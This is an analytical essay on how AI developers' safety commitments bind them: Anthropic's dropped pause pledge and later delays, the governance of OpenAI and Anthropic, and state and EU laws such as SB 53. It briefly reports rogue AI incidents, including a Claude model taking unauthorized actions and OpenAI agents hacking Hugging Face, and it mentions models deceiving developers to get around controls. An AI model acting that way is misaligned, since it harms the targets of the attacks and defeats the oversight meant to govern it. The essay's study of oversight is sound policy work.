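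This is a good reason to doubt that a pause would persuade anyone, but it does not show that continuing is the right choice. Suppose a model in the grey zone has a 10% chance of causing a harm of 200, and pausing causes a loss of 5. The expected harm is 20, so a pause that prevented all of it would be worthwhile even though nobody has shown that the model is dangerous. If rivals would release similar models anyway and the pause prevented only a tenth of the expected harm, it would prevent 2 and would not be worthwhile. The argument for continuing therefore depends on the earlier claim that a pause by one developer achieves little.

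The old policy required Anthropic to stop unless it could show that its safeguards were adequate. The new one allows it to continue while the evidence is unclear, as long as it publishes its reasoning. Anyone who thinks the harm could be irreversible will find this change harder to accept than Karnofsky does.

### What the old policy achieved

Karnofsky credits the old policy with one clear improvement, making Anthropic's models much harder to jailbreak for help with biological and chemical weapons. He believes this would not have happened without something very like the policy. Researchers developed classifiers, separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous exchanges, largely because of pressure from the policy. Many departments then had to run the classifiers in the company's products, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and decide who should be exempt. A public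 goal backed by the leadership gave busy people a reason to cooperate, but he is unsure whether the result justified the effort.

He is less positive about security. The policy led to a concerted company-wide effort, including limits on how much data could leave Anthropic's systems, which make it harder to copy a large model. But he worries that this focus on weight theft took attention away from many small, ordinary improvements that would have protected against a wider range of attacks.

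According to Karnofsky, the policy influenced Anthropic mostly because everyone there knew that the company had publicly declared a goal and that missing it would be embarrassing. He also noticed that when staff considered weakening a safeguard, someone often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next public report. On this account, Anthropic can keep most of the benefit without threatening to pause.

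But in 2025 the company needed its level 3 protections ready before it could launch a model it believed might require them. The prospect of a delayed launch may have made the goal urgent, and Karnofsky's evidence cannot separate that effect from the effect of embarrassment. He says the urgency disappeared when the company turned to the next level, and he blames unrealistic targets. But the consequences of missing those targets were also further away.

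### Restraint without a pledge

Anthropic has paused or delayed work several times since it dropped the promise. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after incidents disclosed in late July, including one in which its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorized actions. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), it also suspended some cybersecurity tests and had resumed most of the paused work by the time it announced the pause. OpenAI had already said it had paused some work for safety reasons.

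Two leading developers therefore held back in the same summer without an agreement, which is some evidence that a developer that holds back doesn't always do so alone. But both were reacting to problems with their own models, and the pauses were short. A rival also cannot match a pause if it learns about the pause only when it is nearly over.

On November 30, Amodei disclosed three further measures.

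| Measure | Reason given | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Holding back the general release of new frontier models | Classifiers that detect misuse were not good enough for more capable models | When Anthropic has improved them |
| Delaying full internal use of one frontier model | More testing and stronger monitoring | When Anthropic is ready to use it fully |
| Delaying the start of training for the next model | Security of the weights and better alignment | After at least six weeks, or later if progress by January is unsatisfactory |

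Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei on the first two but says the release was delayed by six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, makes clear that the delay was to training. Amodei wrote that no security incident caused the delay. He called six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

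The company has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others. Yet Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that its shares rose by about 7% after the announcement. One day's trading is weak evidence, and some investors may have concluded only that the next model would be powerful. But if investors reward caution, a developer loses less by slowing down than Karnofsky assumes in his first argument. The delay would then also be weaker evidence that the company cares about safety, because a company that cared little about it would also lose less by delaying.

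These delays weaken the claim that a company will never slow down without a binding pledge. They also show that Anthropic's leaders think delaying alone can be worthwhile. Karnofsky never ruled that out, since he objected to committing in advance to pause regardless of circumstances.

A pledge matters most when a company would lose a lot by holding back. Suppose a company values the safety gained from a delay at 10. It will delay without a pledge if it loses 6 by doing so, but if it loses 30, it will delay only if something binds it. Anthropic's conduct in 2026 is evidence about delays of several weeks, whereas its old policy might have required it to stop for years. The company is trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help develop a stronger one, but Amodei wants the law to require perhaps 60 to 90 days. The difference gives a rough idea of how much longer a developer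 would accept waiting if its rivals had to wait too.

Amodei defends Anthropic by citing its record. In October he listed sacrifices it had made for safety, including holding back Mythos for four months, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not, and that circumstances can force its decisions in ways outsiders do not see. Because Amodei chose the examples himself, they cannot show how often each happens. Shortly before Anthropic's stock market debut in November, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared that the company was not a safe AI developer.

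Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy around that time. Even if that part was the threshold for automated research, Appendix A would require a delay only if the company was also clearly ahead or all its relevant competitors had strong safeguards. Amodei presented the November measures as voluntary and said he hoped to formalize them over time. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on December 2.

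Anthropic could make the release hold binding by publishing the standard that its classifiers must meet and letting an outside evaluator, such as METR, which already works inside the company, decide whether they meet it. If Anthropic intends to wait until the classifiers are good enough, it would give up only the option of changing its mind if a competitor released a better model first.

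## Corporate structures meant to bind OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic could drop its pledge to pause because its own board had the power to approve a new policy. A company can try to prevent such reversals by giving some control to people who gain nothing when it moves faster. OpenAI put a charity in charge of its business, and Anthropic created a trust that elects most of its directors. Such an arrangement, like an independent central bank, works only if the people who gave up the power cannot easily take it back.

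### How owners can cancel their own safety clause

As with the bet in Schelling's house example, a safety clause stops binding once everyone who signed it gains by cancelling it.

Suppose a company's founders own 20% of it and investors own 80%. To attract staff and reassure customers, they have agreed to delay any model that fails a safety test. A model then fails. The company would be worth 100 if it released the model now and 70 if it waited. Releasing it now would also expose the public to an expected harm of 60, and the founders would give up 10 to avoid feeling guilty about that harm.

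| | Founders | Investors | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the clause | 14 | 56 | 0 |
| Cancel it | 10 | 80 | −60 |
| Cancel it, and investors pay the founders 10 | 20 | 70 | −60 |

The founders would rather keep the clause than cancel it without compensation. But the investors gain so much from cancelling it that they can pay the founders to agree and leave both groups better off. The public loses far more than the owners gain, but it has no say in the decision.

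Now suppose an outside party must also consent to removing the clause. If that party gives full weight to the harm to the public, it would want at least 60 in return. The owners gain only 20 between them, so they can't offer enough and the clause stays. They could still remove it if the outsider would accept less than 20, or if they could replace the outsider for less than that.

### OpenAI's Charter and the cap on returns

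OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its Charter, published in 2018, commits it to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger for the commitment would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

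A developer that expects to help the winner has less reason to cut corners to avoid losing. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, this would count as lower enmity. But OpenAI itself judges whether a rival is careful enough and how close it is to success, and the Charter leaves the details to later agreements. No rival has a contract entitling it to OpenAI's help, and OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause.

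In 2019 OpenAI needed more money for computing power, so it set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI warned them that it would be wise to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation".

A cap of this kind reduces the incentive to race for enormous profits, because the owners would not receive most of them. But a hundredfold return is still large enough to turn $10 million into $1 billion. According to press reports, OpenAI had also agreed by 2023 to let the cap rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it about every four years.

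### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board used its power over the company to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive on November 17, 2023. The board accused him of not being "consistently candid" with it (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power*). Four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure, Altman was set to return, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

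Nobody seriously disputed that OpenAI's directors had the right to dismiss Sam Altman. But more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many of them also had money at stake, because they had been about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. The directors could have kept control of OpenAI, but it might have lost most of its staff and much of its value.

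An outsider who can veto a change to the contract has little power if the founders and staff can leave and do the same work elsewhere, a weakness the small example leaves out.

There is little evidence that the episode was a defeat for safety, though it is often described as one. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The directors also explained themselves so poorly that employees had little reason to take their side. A board that had published a specific and serious safety concern might have kept more support. Still, the nonprofit's control failed the first time the board used it against the chief executive.

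### The restructuring of 2025

Investors then pressed for a more conventional company. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. Under a later deal, the Japanese investor SoftBank could withhold at least $10 billion if the change was not complete by the end of 2025. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that the nonprofit own shares in the business but no longer control it.

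This plan needed more than the owners' consent. American states rely on their attorneys general to protect charitable assets because the public a charity serves usually cannot sue. OpenAI was a Delaware nonprofit with its headquarters in California, so both states' attorneys general could go to court if it gave up its assets for too little money or abandoned its purpose. The attorneys general could not share in the deal's profits, and OpenAI's investors could not replace them, so they were much closer to the outsider in the example than the directors of 2023 had been.

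In May 2025, after talks with the offices of the California and Delaware attorneys general, OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would stay in control. It completed the restructuring that October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, and Microsoft about 27%.

| Term | Before | After October 2025 | Who had the power to insist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | The nonprofit's board governs it | The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them | Attorneys general |
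| Investors' returns | Capped | Uncapped | Investors |
| Priority of the mission over profit | Applies to all decisions | Directors may consider only the mission on safety and security, but balance it against profit elsewhere | Attorneys general, for the part that survived |
| Safety committee | OpenAI sets its powers | A foundation committee can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds allow it | Attorneys general |
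| Promise to assist a safer rival | A statement in the Charter | Not among the terms that Delaware announced | Nobody outside OpenAI |

Ending the cap left the nonprofit better off in some cases and worse off in others. Suppose investors had put in 10 and could take out up to 1,000 under a hundredfold cap. If the company eventually paid out 1,000, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old terms and 260 with a 26% stake. If it paid out 5,000, the nonprofit would have received 4,000 under the old terms and 1,300 under the new ones. The nonprofit would receive the same amount under either set of terms if the payout were about 1,350. It therefore gave up part of its claim on an extreme success, the case for which OpenAI had designed the cap, in return for more in ordinary ones. It also received a right to further shares if the company's value rises enough.

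The attorneys general secured several terms that make evasion harder. OpenAI must give them advance notice of significant changes in governance, and it promised California that it would stay in the state. The chair of the safety committee, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may observe the company's board meetings but may not join its board. However, almost all of the foundation's other directors sat on both boards at first, so most of the people supervising the company were also running it. Delaware gave the foundation a year to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who do not sit on the company's board.

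### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It was never a charity, so no attorney general has a similar claim on it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty makes it harder for investors to sue directors for putting safety ahead of profit. But it does little to compel reluctant directors to be careful, since Delaware law lets only shareholders sue over the balance.

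Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to supply directors who do want to be careful. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company. They hold Class T stock, which brings no profits but lets them elect directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that this right grew in stages. Since February 2026 it has covered four of the seven board seats. The trustees choose their own successors, so neither the founders nor the investors can simply appoint friendlier ones.

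Anthropic's 2023 design allowed a large enough supermajority of stockholders to change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required share rose as the trust became more powerful. Anthropic called this a failsafe for an experimental arrangement. The provision is a sensible precaution against incompetent trustees, but in a dispute over safety it would give the final decision to stockholders, who profit from a release.

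The strength of the trust depends on how much of the stock is needed to override it, a figure Anthropic did not publish in 2023. A 60% threshold would protect the trust much less than a 95% threshold. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis from early October 2026, found no override in the company's certificate of incorporation. The certificate allows Anthropic to convert Class T stock into ordinary shares only if the trust and supermajorities of several share classes agree. From this, loops inferred that any way of dismantling the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was still secret. The Voting Agreement, also secret, might restrict whom the trust can appoint.

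The trust has also been slow to use its power. One of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in late October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders. Under the certificate in force before the public offering, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would normally break a tie. For five months, the trustees controlled a majority of the board's seats but had chosen only half of its sitting directors, which they could have fixed by filling the empty seat.

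In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trustees more influence over its safety assessments. Besides the right to request outside reviews, they gained a say in who conducts them, and the company has to brief them regularly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also lets the trustees decide that a public report has left out too much, and that decision can make a review compulsory. Reviewers see almost everything and can publish criticism of Anthropic, as long as they protect confidential details.

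These powers concern information more than decisions. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report, but it does not publish a report with each new model, so a review may arrive after a release. Unless a report relies heavily on the risks from rivals' models, management tells the trustees after it has decided.

### What the public offering changed

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its new charter keeps the trust's four board seats and adds a founders' share, Class F, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters and no claim on profits. The founders can therefore fill the other three seats. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the company's warning that ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. If most of the founders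 cannot agree on how to vote their share, its votes are cast in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their joint company for 90 days.

| Group | Directors it elects | Other powers |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Four, one of them subject to a further check | Can remove the directors it elects |
| Founders, through Class F | Three | 50.1% of general votes |
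| Public shareholders | None while the founders agree | 49.9% of general votes, which also include the founders' ordinary shares |
| Employees, through Class E | None directly | Votes on a few specified matters |
| Amazon, Google and other holders of Class N | None | Contracts to supply and finance computing power |

The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* describes the founders' extra votes as a way to insulate them from outside shareholders. Those votes may also protect the trust, because if an override counts general votes, outside shareholders cannot reach even a simple majority without the founders.

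Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that Anthropic's founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, employees can get a vote on one of the trust's four seats, called the "designated" seat. When the trust appoints someone to that seat, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and put the question to an employee vote.

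The designated director holds only one of seven seats but has the deciding vote in a dispute, because the founders can fill three seats and the trust can freely fill three others. If the committee objects to the trust's choice for the designated seat, the staff decide whether the trust gets the person it wants. At OpenAI, employees reversed the board's decision by threatening to leave. Anthropic has given its employees a formal say in part of a similar dispute. This may make a walkout less likely, but trustees who want to slow the company down may have to persuade employees who own shares in it.

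Before the filing, the Wall Street Journal reported that the trust could block important decisions under terms the company had not disclosed. The article ran in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). The trustees' ordinary influence is more indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management under the filing. They can choose directors and give advice, but a majority of the board would have to order a delay.

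### Whether the structures hold under financial pressure

OpenAI's change of plan in 2025 is the best evidence that such structures can work. Investors with billions of dollars at stake wanted the nonprofit to give up control, but two state officials who had no financial interest in the outcome prevented it. Anthropic's trustees also have real power, because they can replace most of the company's directors without asking the investors. A chief executive who knows this may be more careful even if the trustees never act, just as the regulator in the closure game never has to close a plant once its threat to do so is credible.

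But OpenAI's investors removed the cap on their returns, and the attorneys general preserved the mission's absolute priority only for safety and security. The attorneys general intervened because OpenAI was reorganising a charity, and they would not have that reason to intervene in a company that started as an ordinary business. Their role does not require them to examine each new model, and their successors may care less about the terms.

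The financial pressure on both companies has since grown. Anthropic's founders each own about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $21 billion at the closing price on November 20. If a long delay cut the share price by 10%, each would lose about $2 billion on paper. Because they have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, about $400 million of that loss would be personal, and the rest would fall on the causes they support. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, puts the company's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due within twelve months of September 30. Directors whom the trust appoints must also deal with these commitments. Suppliers have no votes, but they have rights if Anthropic misses its payments. Zinner notes that the existence of these rights does not show that any supplier has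 used them to pressure the company.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the public offering to put increasing pressure on the structure. Mowshowitz doubts that the trust is well suited to resist that pressure, and thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. In October its four members were a global health executive, a national security expert, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. They may be able to stand up to a chief executive, but they would still depend on others to tell them whether a model was dangerous. This makes their new right to approve outside reviewers more valuable than it first appears.

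OpenAI has postponed its public offering. According to Basu, Altman said the company would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions". A private company avoids daily pressure from a share price, but OpenAI was at the same time seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who had demanded the restructuring.

### Evidence from releases and training

Neither company has published a case in which its outside overseers stopped or delayed a model against management's wishes. OpenAI's safety committee has had the power to halt releases since before the restructuring. When the Associated Press asked the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, in 2025 whether it had ever done so, he declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential, so the committee may have changed decisions without outsiders knowing. In September 2026, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's models had begun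 hacking outside systems months after executives brushed aside internal safety warnings. The committee did not prevent this, and knowing whether the warnings ever reached it would help in judging how well the structure works.

In the clearest test at Anthropic, by contrast, the structure did not stop the company from dropping its pledge to pause. That happened in February 2026, the same month the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. The policy required the board to consult the trustees, and they may have agreed with the change, since there is a serious argument against pausing alone. The episode therefore does not show that they gave in. Amodei announced the delays of November 2026 as the company's own choice and did not attribute them to the trust.

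A power that works through the threat of dismissal would leave few visible traces, so the lack of known cases is not strong evidence that the structures are useless. But without known cases, rivals and regulators have no good reason to rely on the structures yet. The committee and the trust could give them a reason, without revealing technical secrets, by each publishing how many releases and training runs they had examined, how many they had asked management to delay or change, and how often management had agreed. They could publish these figures perhaps six months late.

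## Laws that make developers keep their own safety plans

Until 2026, an American developer that did not follow its own safety framework answered mainly to its board and its critics. California's SB 53 now lets the state fine large developers that break their frameworks, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws, which all combine transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

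Under these laws, a developer writes and publishes a safety plan, and the state penalises departures from it. Legislators leave the developer to decide which tests to run and how much risk is too much. The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite proposed something similar in 1982 and called it enforced self-regulation. The approach suits an industry whose companies know far more than officials do. In Braithwaite's version, though, a regulator had to approve each company's rules before they took effect. California left out that step, so developers decide for themselves how much to promise.

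*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) gives another reason for the design. Legislators risk entrenching bad rules if they act too early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. Because SB 53 makes companies disclose what they know, it could give legislators better evidence for later laws even if its fines deter nobody.

### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers must have a safety framework. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about each model and report serious incidents, but the penalty clause covers only large developers.

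A framework must explain how the developer approaches ten subjects. These include the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. The law sets no minimum standard for any of them, so a developer that rarely used outside evaluators could probably comply by disclosing that.

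| What the developer must disclose | Deadline | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| A material change to the framework, with reasons | Within 30 days | The public |
| Risk assessments of a new model, in summary | By the time of release | The public |
| Risks from internal use, in summary | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | State officials |
| A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | State officials or another suitable authority |

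The developer can change its framework without approval or advance notice. If it expects to break a promise, it can delete the promise before the launch and explain the change up to a month later.

The law defines critical safety incidents narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The last category is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

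Employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks can report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

Late amendments weakened SB 53. According to the California State Assembly, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the final version for protecting so few people. The criticism is fair for contractors, but employees whom SB 53 doesn't protect can still report violations of it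 under California's general whistleblower law.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and large developers must register with the state by then. It uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53 and a very similar definition of catastrophic risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, but the public has no right to see the reports. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) describes the dedicated enforcement team that the state announced on November 17.

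The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A more detailed code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act by other means.

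The code requires more than SB 53. Signatories must define in advance which risks they would accept, and must not proceed with a model that poses greater ones. They must also send their full framework, and each update, to EU officials within five business days of confirming it.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
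| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Begins January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

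Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) is the source for the New York fines and reports that the Illinois law also starts in 2027.

### How much a fine of $1 million matters

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing reported by Fortune. At that rate, it takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. New York's $3 million fine equals about 23 minutes of revenue, and the EU's fine of 3% of annual revenue equals eleven days.

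Suppose a framework requires a test that would delay a release by a week and cost the developer $200 million. If the fine for skipping the test is $1 million and the state has a 50% chance of proving the violation, the expected fine is $0.5 million. Better detection would barely help, because a developer certain to be caught would still pay only $1 million. With a 50% chance of proof, being caught would have to cost the developer a further $399 million in some other way to deter it.

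A court might supply part of this by counting each day or each model as a separate violation, since the law does not explain what counts as one. In the example, however, the state would need more than 400 violations.

Publicity is a more promising deterrent. A company worth $1 trillion loses $399 million in value when its share price falls by about 0.04%, so even mild disapproval from investors would be enough to deter it. But investors might approve of the faster release, and then publicity would not deter the company.

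A lawsuit also involves discovery, in which each side can demand the other's documents. Emails showing that managers knew about a skipped test could drive away customers and staff, and help other people sue. Only the Attorney General can seek the SB 53 penalty, but someone injured by a model could sue for negligence and cite the developer's failure to follow its framework as evidence of carelessness. Shareholders could sue if false statements about safety had cost them money. But these private suits require a loss, so no one can bring them against a developer that skips a test without causing one.

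### The allegations against OpenAI

The first public allegation under SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect. It concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released on February 5, 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the release as the company's first with safeguards for "High" capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but could not rule it out.

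The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework also required safeguards against misalignment at that level, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. OpenAI said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, that this model could not, and that it was confident it had complied with the law.

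OpenAI may have been right about what it meant, but a promise restrains a company very little if the company can wait until after the launch to decide what an unclear sentence means.

In September the same group accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised for its Astra models, including some on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This allegation is easier to check because anyone can look for the documents. No SB 53 penalty appears to have followed either complaint.

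The most serious incident so far fell outside SB 53 because, under the law's definitions, losing control of a model is not reportable in itself unless someone is hurt. In July 2026, hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs in the preceding weeks and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, calls the gap a mistake.

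The complaint's title page instead cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Under these older laws, the state can ask a court to order changes at OpenAI, whereas under SB 53 it can seek only a fine. The Attorney General also argues that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control of its experiments. If a court agrees, safety promises had legal force in California even without a special AI law.

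In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It may have done so because a company exposed to broad nuisance claims would prefer a specific rule it knows how to follow.

### How enforcement can shrink a promise

A developer that expects fines for broken promises can respond by promising less. Suppose it promises to run *m* safety tests before a release. It does not know how many it can finish in time, and any number from 0 to 10 is equally likely. Each promised test is worth 1 to the developer, because promises reassure customers, staff and officials. The state fines it *t* for each promised test it does not finish.

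The developer falls short with probability *m*/10. When it does, it misses *m*/2 tests on average, so the expected number of missed tests is *m*²/20. Its expected payoff is therefore *m* − *tm*²/20, which is highest at *m* = 10/*t* when *t* is at least 1.

| Fine per missed test | Tests promised | Chance of keeping the whole promise | Tests finished on average, if the developer stops at its promise |
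|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0% | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 50% | 3.75 |
| 5 | 2 | 80% | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1 | 90% | 0.95 |

A regulator that counted only broken promises would consider the highest fine a great success, even though the developer does less than a fifth as much testing under it as under the lowest fine.

The table assumes that the developer tries to keep its promise even when the penalty for breaking it is small or absent. If the developer would instead ignore an unenforced promise and run only one test, a fine of 2 or 5 would increase testing. Enforcement therefore does the most good where companies were not taking their promises seriously, and it may do harm where they already were.

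Developers can also weaken their commitments by wording them vaguely. Nobody can easily prove that a company failed to test "appropriately", so a vague promise may provide much of the reassurance of a precise one with little risk of a fine.

Anthropic's behaviour is consistent with the model. In December 2025 it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document, so missing a goal in the voluntary policy is not automatically a violation of the law. It dropped its pledge to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The timing is weak evidence, because Karnofsky gave other reasons for the decision and a $1 million fine would hardly have influenced it. Karnofsky's remark that he would have written a far less ambitious policy if he had expected people to treat it as sacred is better evidence, because public criticism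 affected him the way a fine affects the developer in the model.

But developers' low scores in 2025 for their policies on halting development show that they were making weak promises before these laws. Keeping two documents can also be better than weakening one, since a company can still set itself ambitious goals outside the law. Outsiders then need to know which promises the state can enforce.

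A legal minimum limits how far developers can shrink their promises. If the law in the example required at least 4 tests, a developer facing a fine of 5 would have to promise 4 tests instead of 2, and would finish an average of 3.2 instead of 1.8. SB 53 sets a much weaker minimum, because it lists subjects that a plan must cover but requires no minimum level of safety.

Even so, the law applies to competitors that might otherwise publish nothing. In the stag hunt, a developer whose rival must follow a published plan has some reason to expect the rival to be careful, and so to be careful itself. California could strengthen this effect by requiring, say, 60 days' notice before a weaker framework takes effect, so that developers couldn't delete a promise just before a launch.

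### Amodei's proposals

On November 30, 2026 Amodei proposed that Congress go well beyond disclosure. His plan has five parts, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out:

- Developers would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test these models, and the government could block their release, training or internal use.
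- Evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A developer would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

A law of this kind would answer Anthropic's main objection to pausing alone, because rivals would have to wait too. Amodei argues that a single company's defection could endanger the public even if the others were careful. The penalty would still have to exceed what a developer gains by defecting. According to BestHub, an earlier Anthropic framework tied penalties to worldwide revenue and raised them for repeat violations. Such penalties would be closer in scale to Europe's than to California's.

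The power to block a model has the same weakness as the regulator's threat in the closure game. Officials would have to use it after a company had spent billions on the model and customers were waiting for it. Amodei wants a clear administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions, but that would not make officials more willing to block a model. Requiring approval before release would help, because the model would then stay off the market unless officials acted.

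A fixed wait requires less courage from officials. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, give its length as 60 to 90 days. Researchers could keep using the older model during the wait, so the new model's successor would be delayed by less than the full wait. If the new model makes research *r* times as fast as the old one does, a wait of *W* days delays the successor by *W*(1 − 1/*r*) days, provided the work on it would not be finished during the wait.

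| Length of the wait | Delay if the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast | Delay if it makes research 4 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, as Anthropic is trying | 5 days | 11 days |
| 60 days | 20 days | 45 days |
| 90 days | 30 days | 68 days |

The rule would therefore slow developers little when new models add little to research, and most when progress is accelerating sharply. But it would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer might avoid the wait by dividing one large advance into several smaller ones. Outsiders cannot see how a company uses a model internally, so the wait would depend on the embedded evaluators to detect violations.

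### Regulatory capture and federal preemption

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls the plan regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation for their own benefit. He argues that large developers can afford the fixed costs of compliance, but businesses that make many small custom models cannot.

The arithmetic supports his argument if the rules apply to every developer. Compliance costs of $20 million a year are 0.03% of revenue for a company that takes in $68 billion, and 40% for one that takes in $50 million. Under SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, the same costs would be at most 4% of a covered company's revenue.

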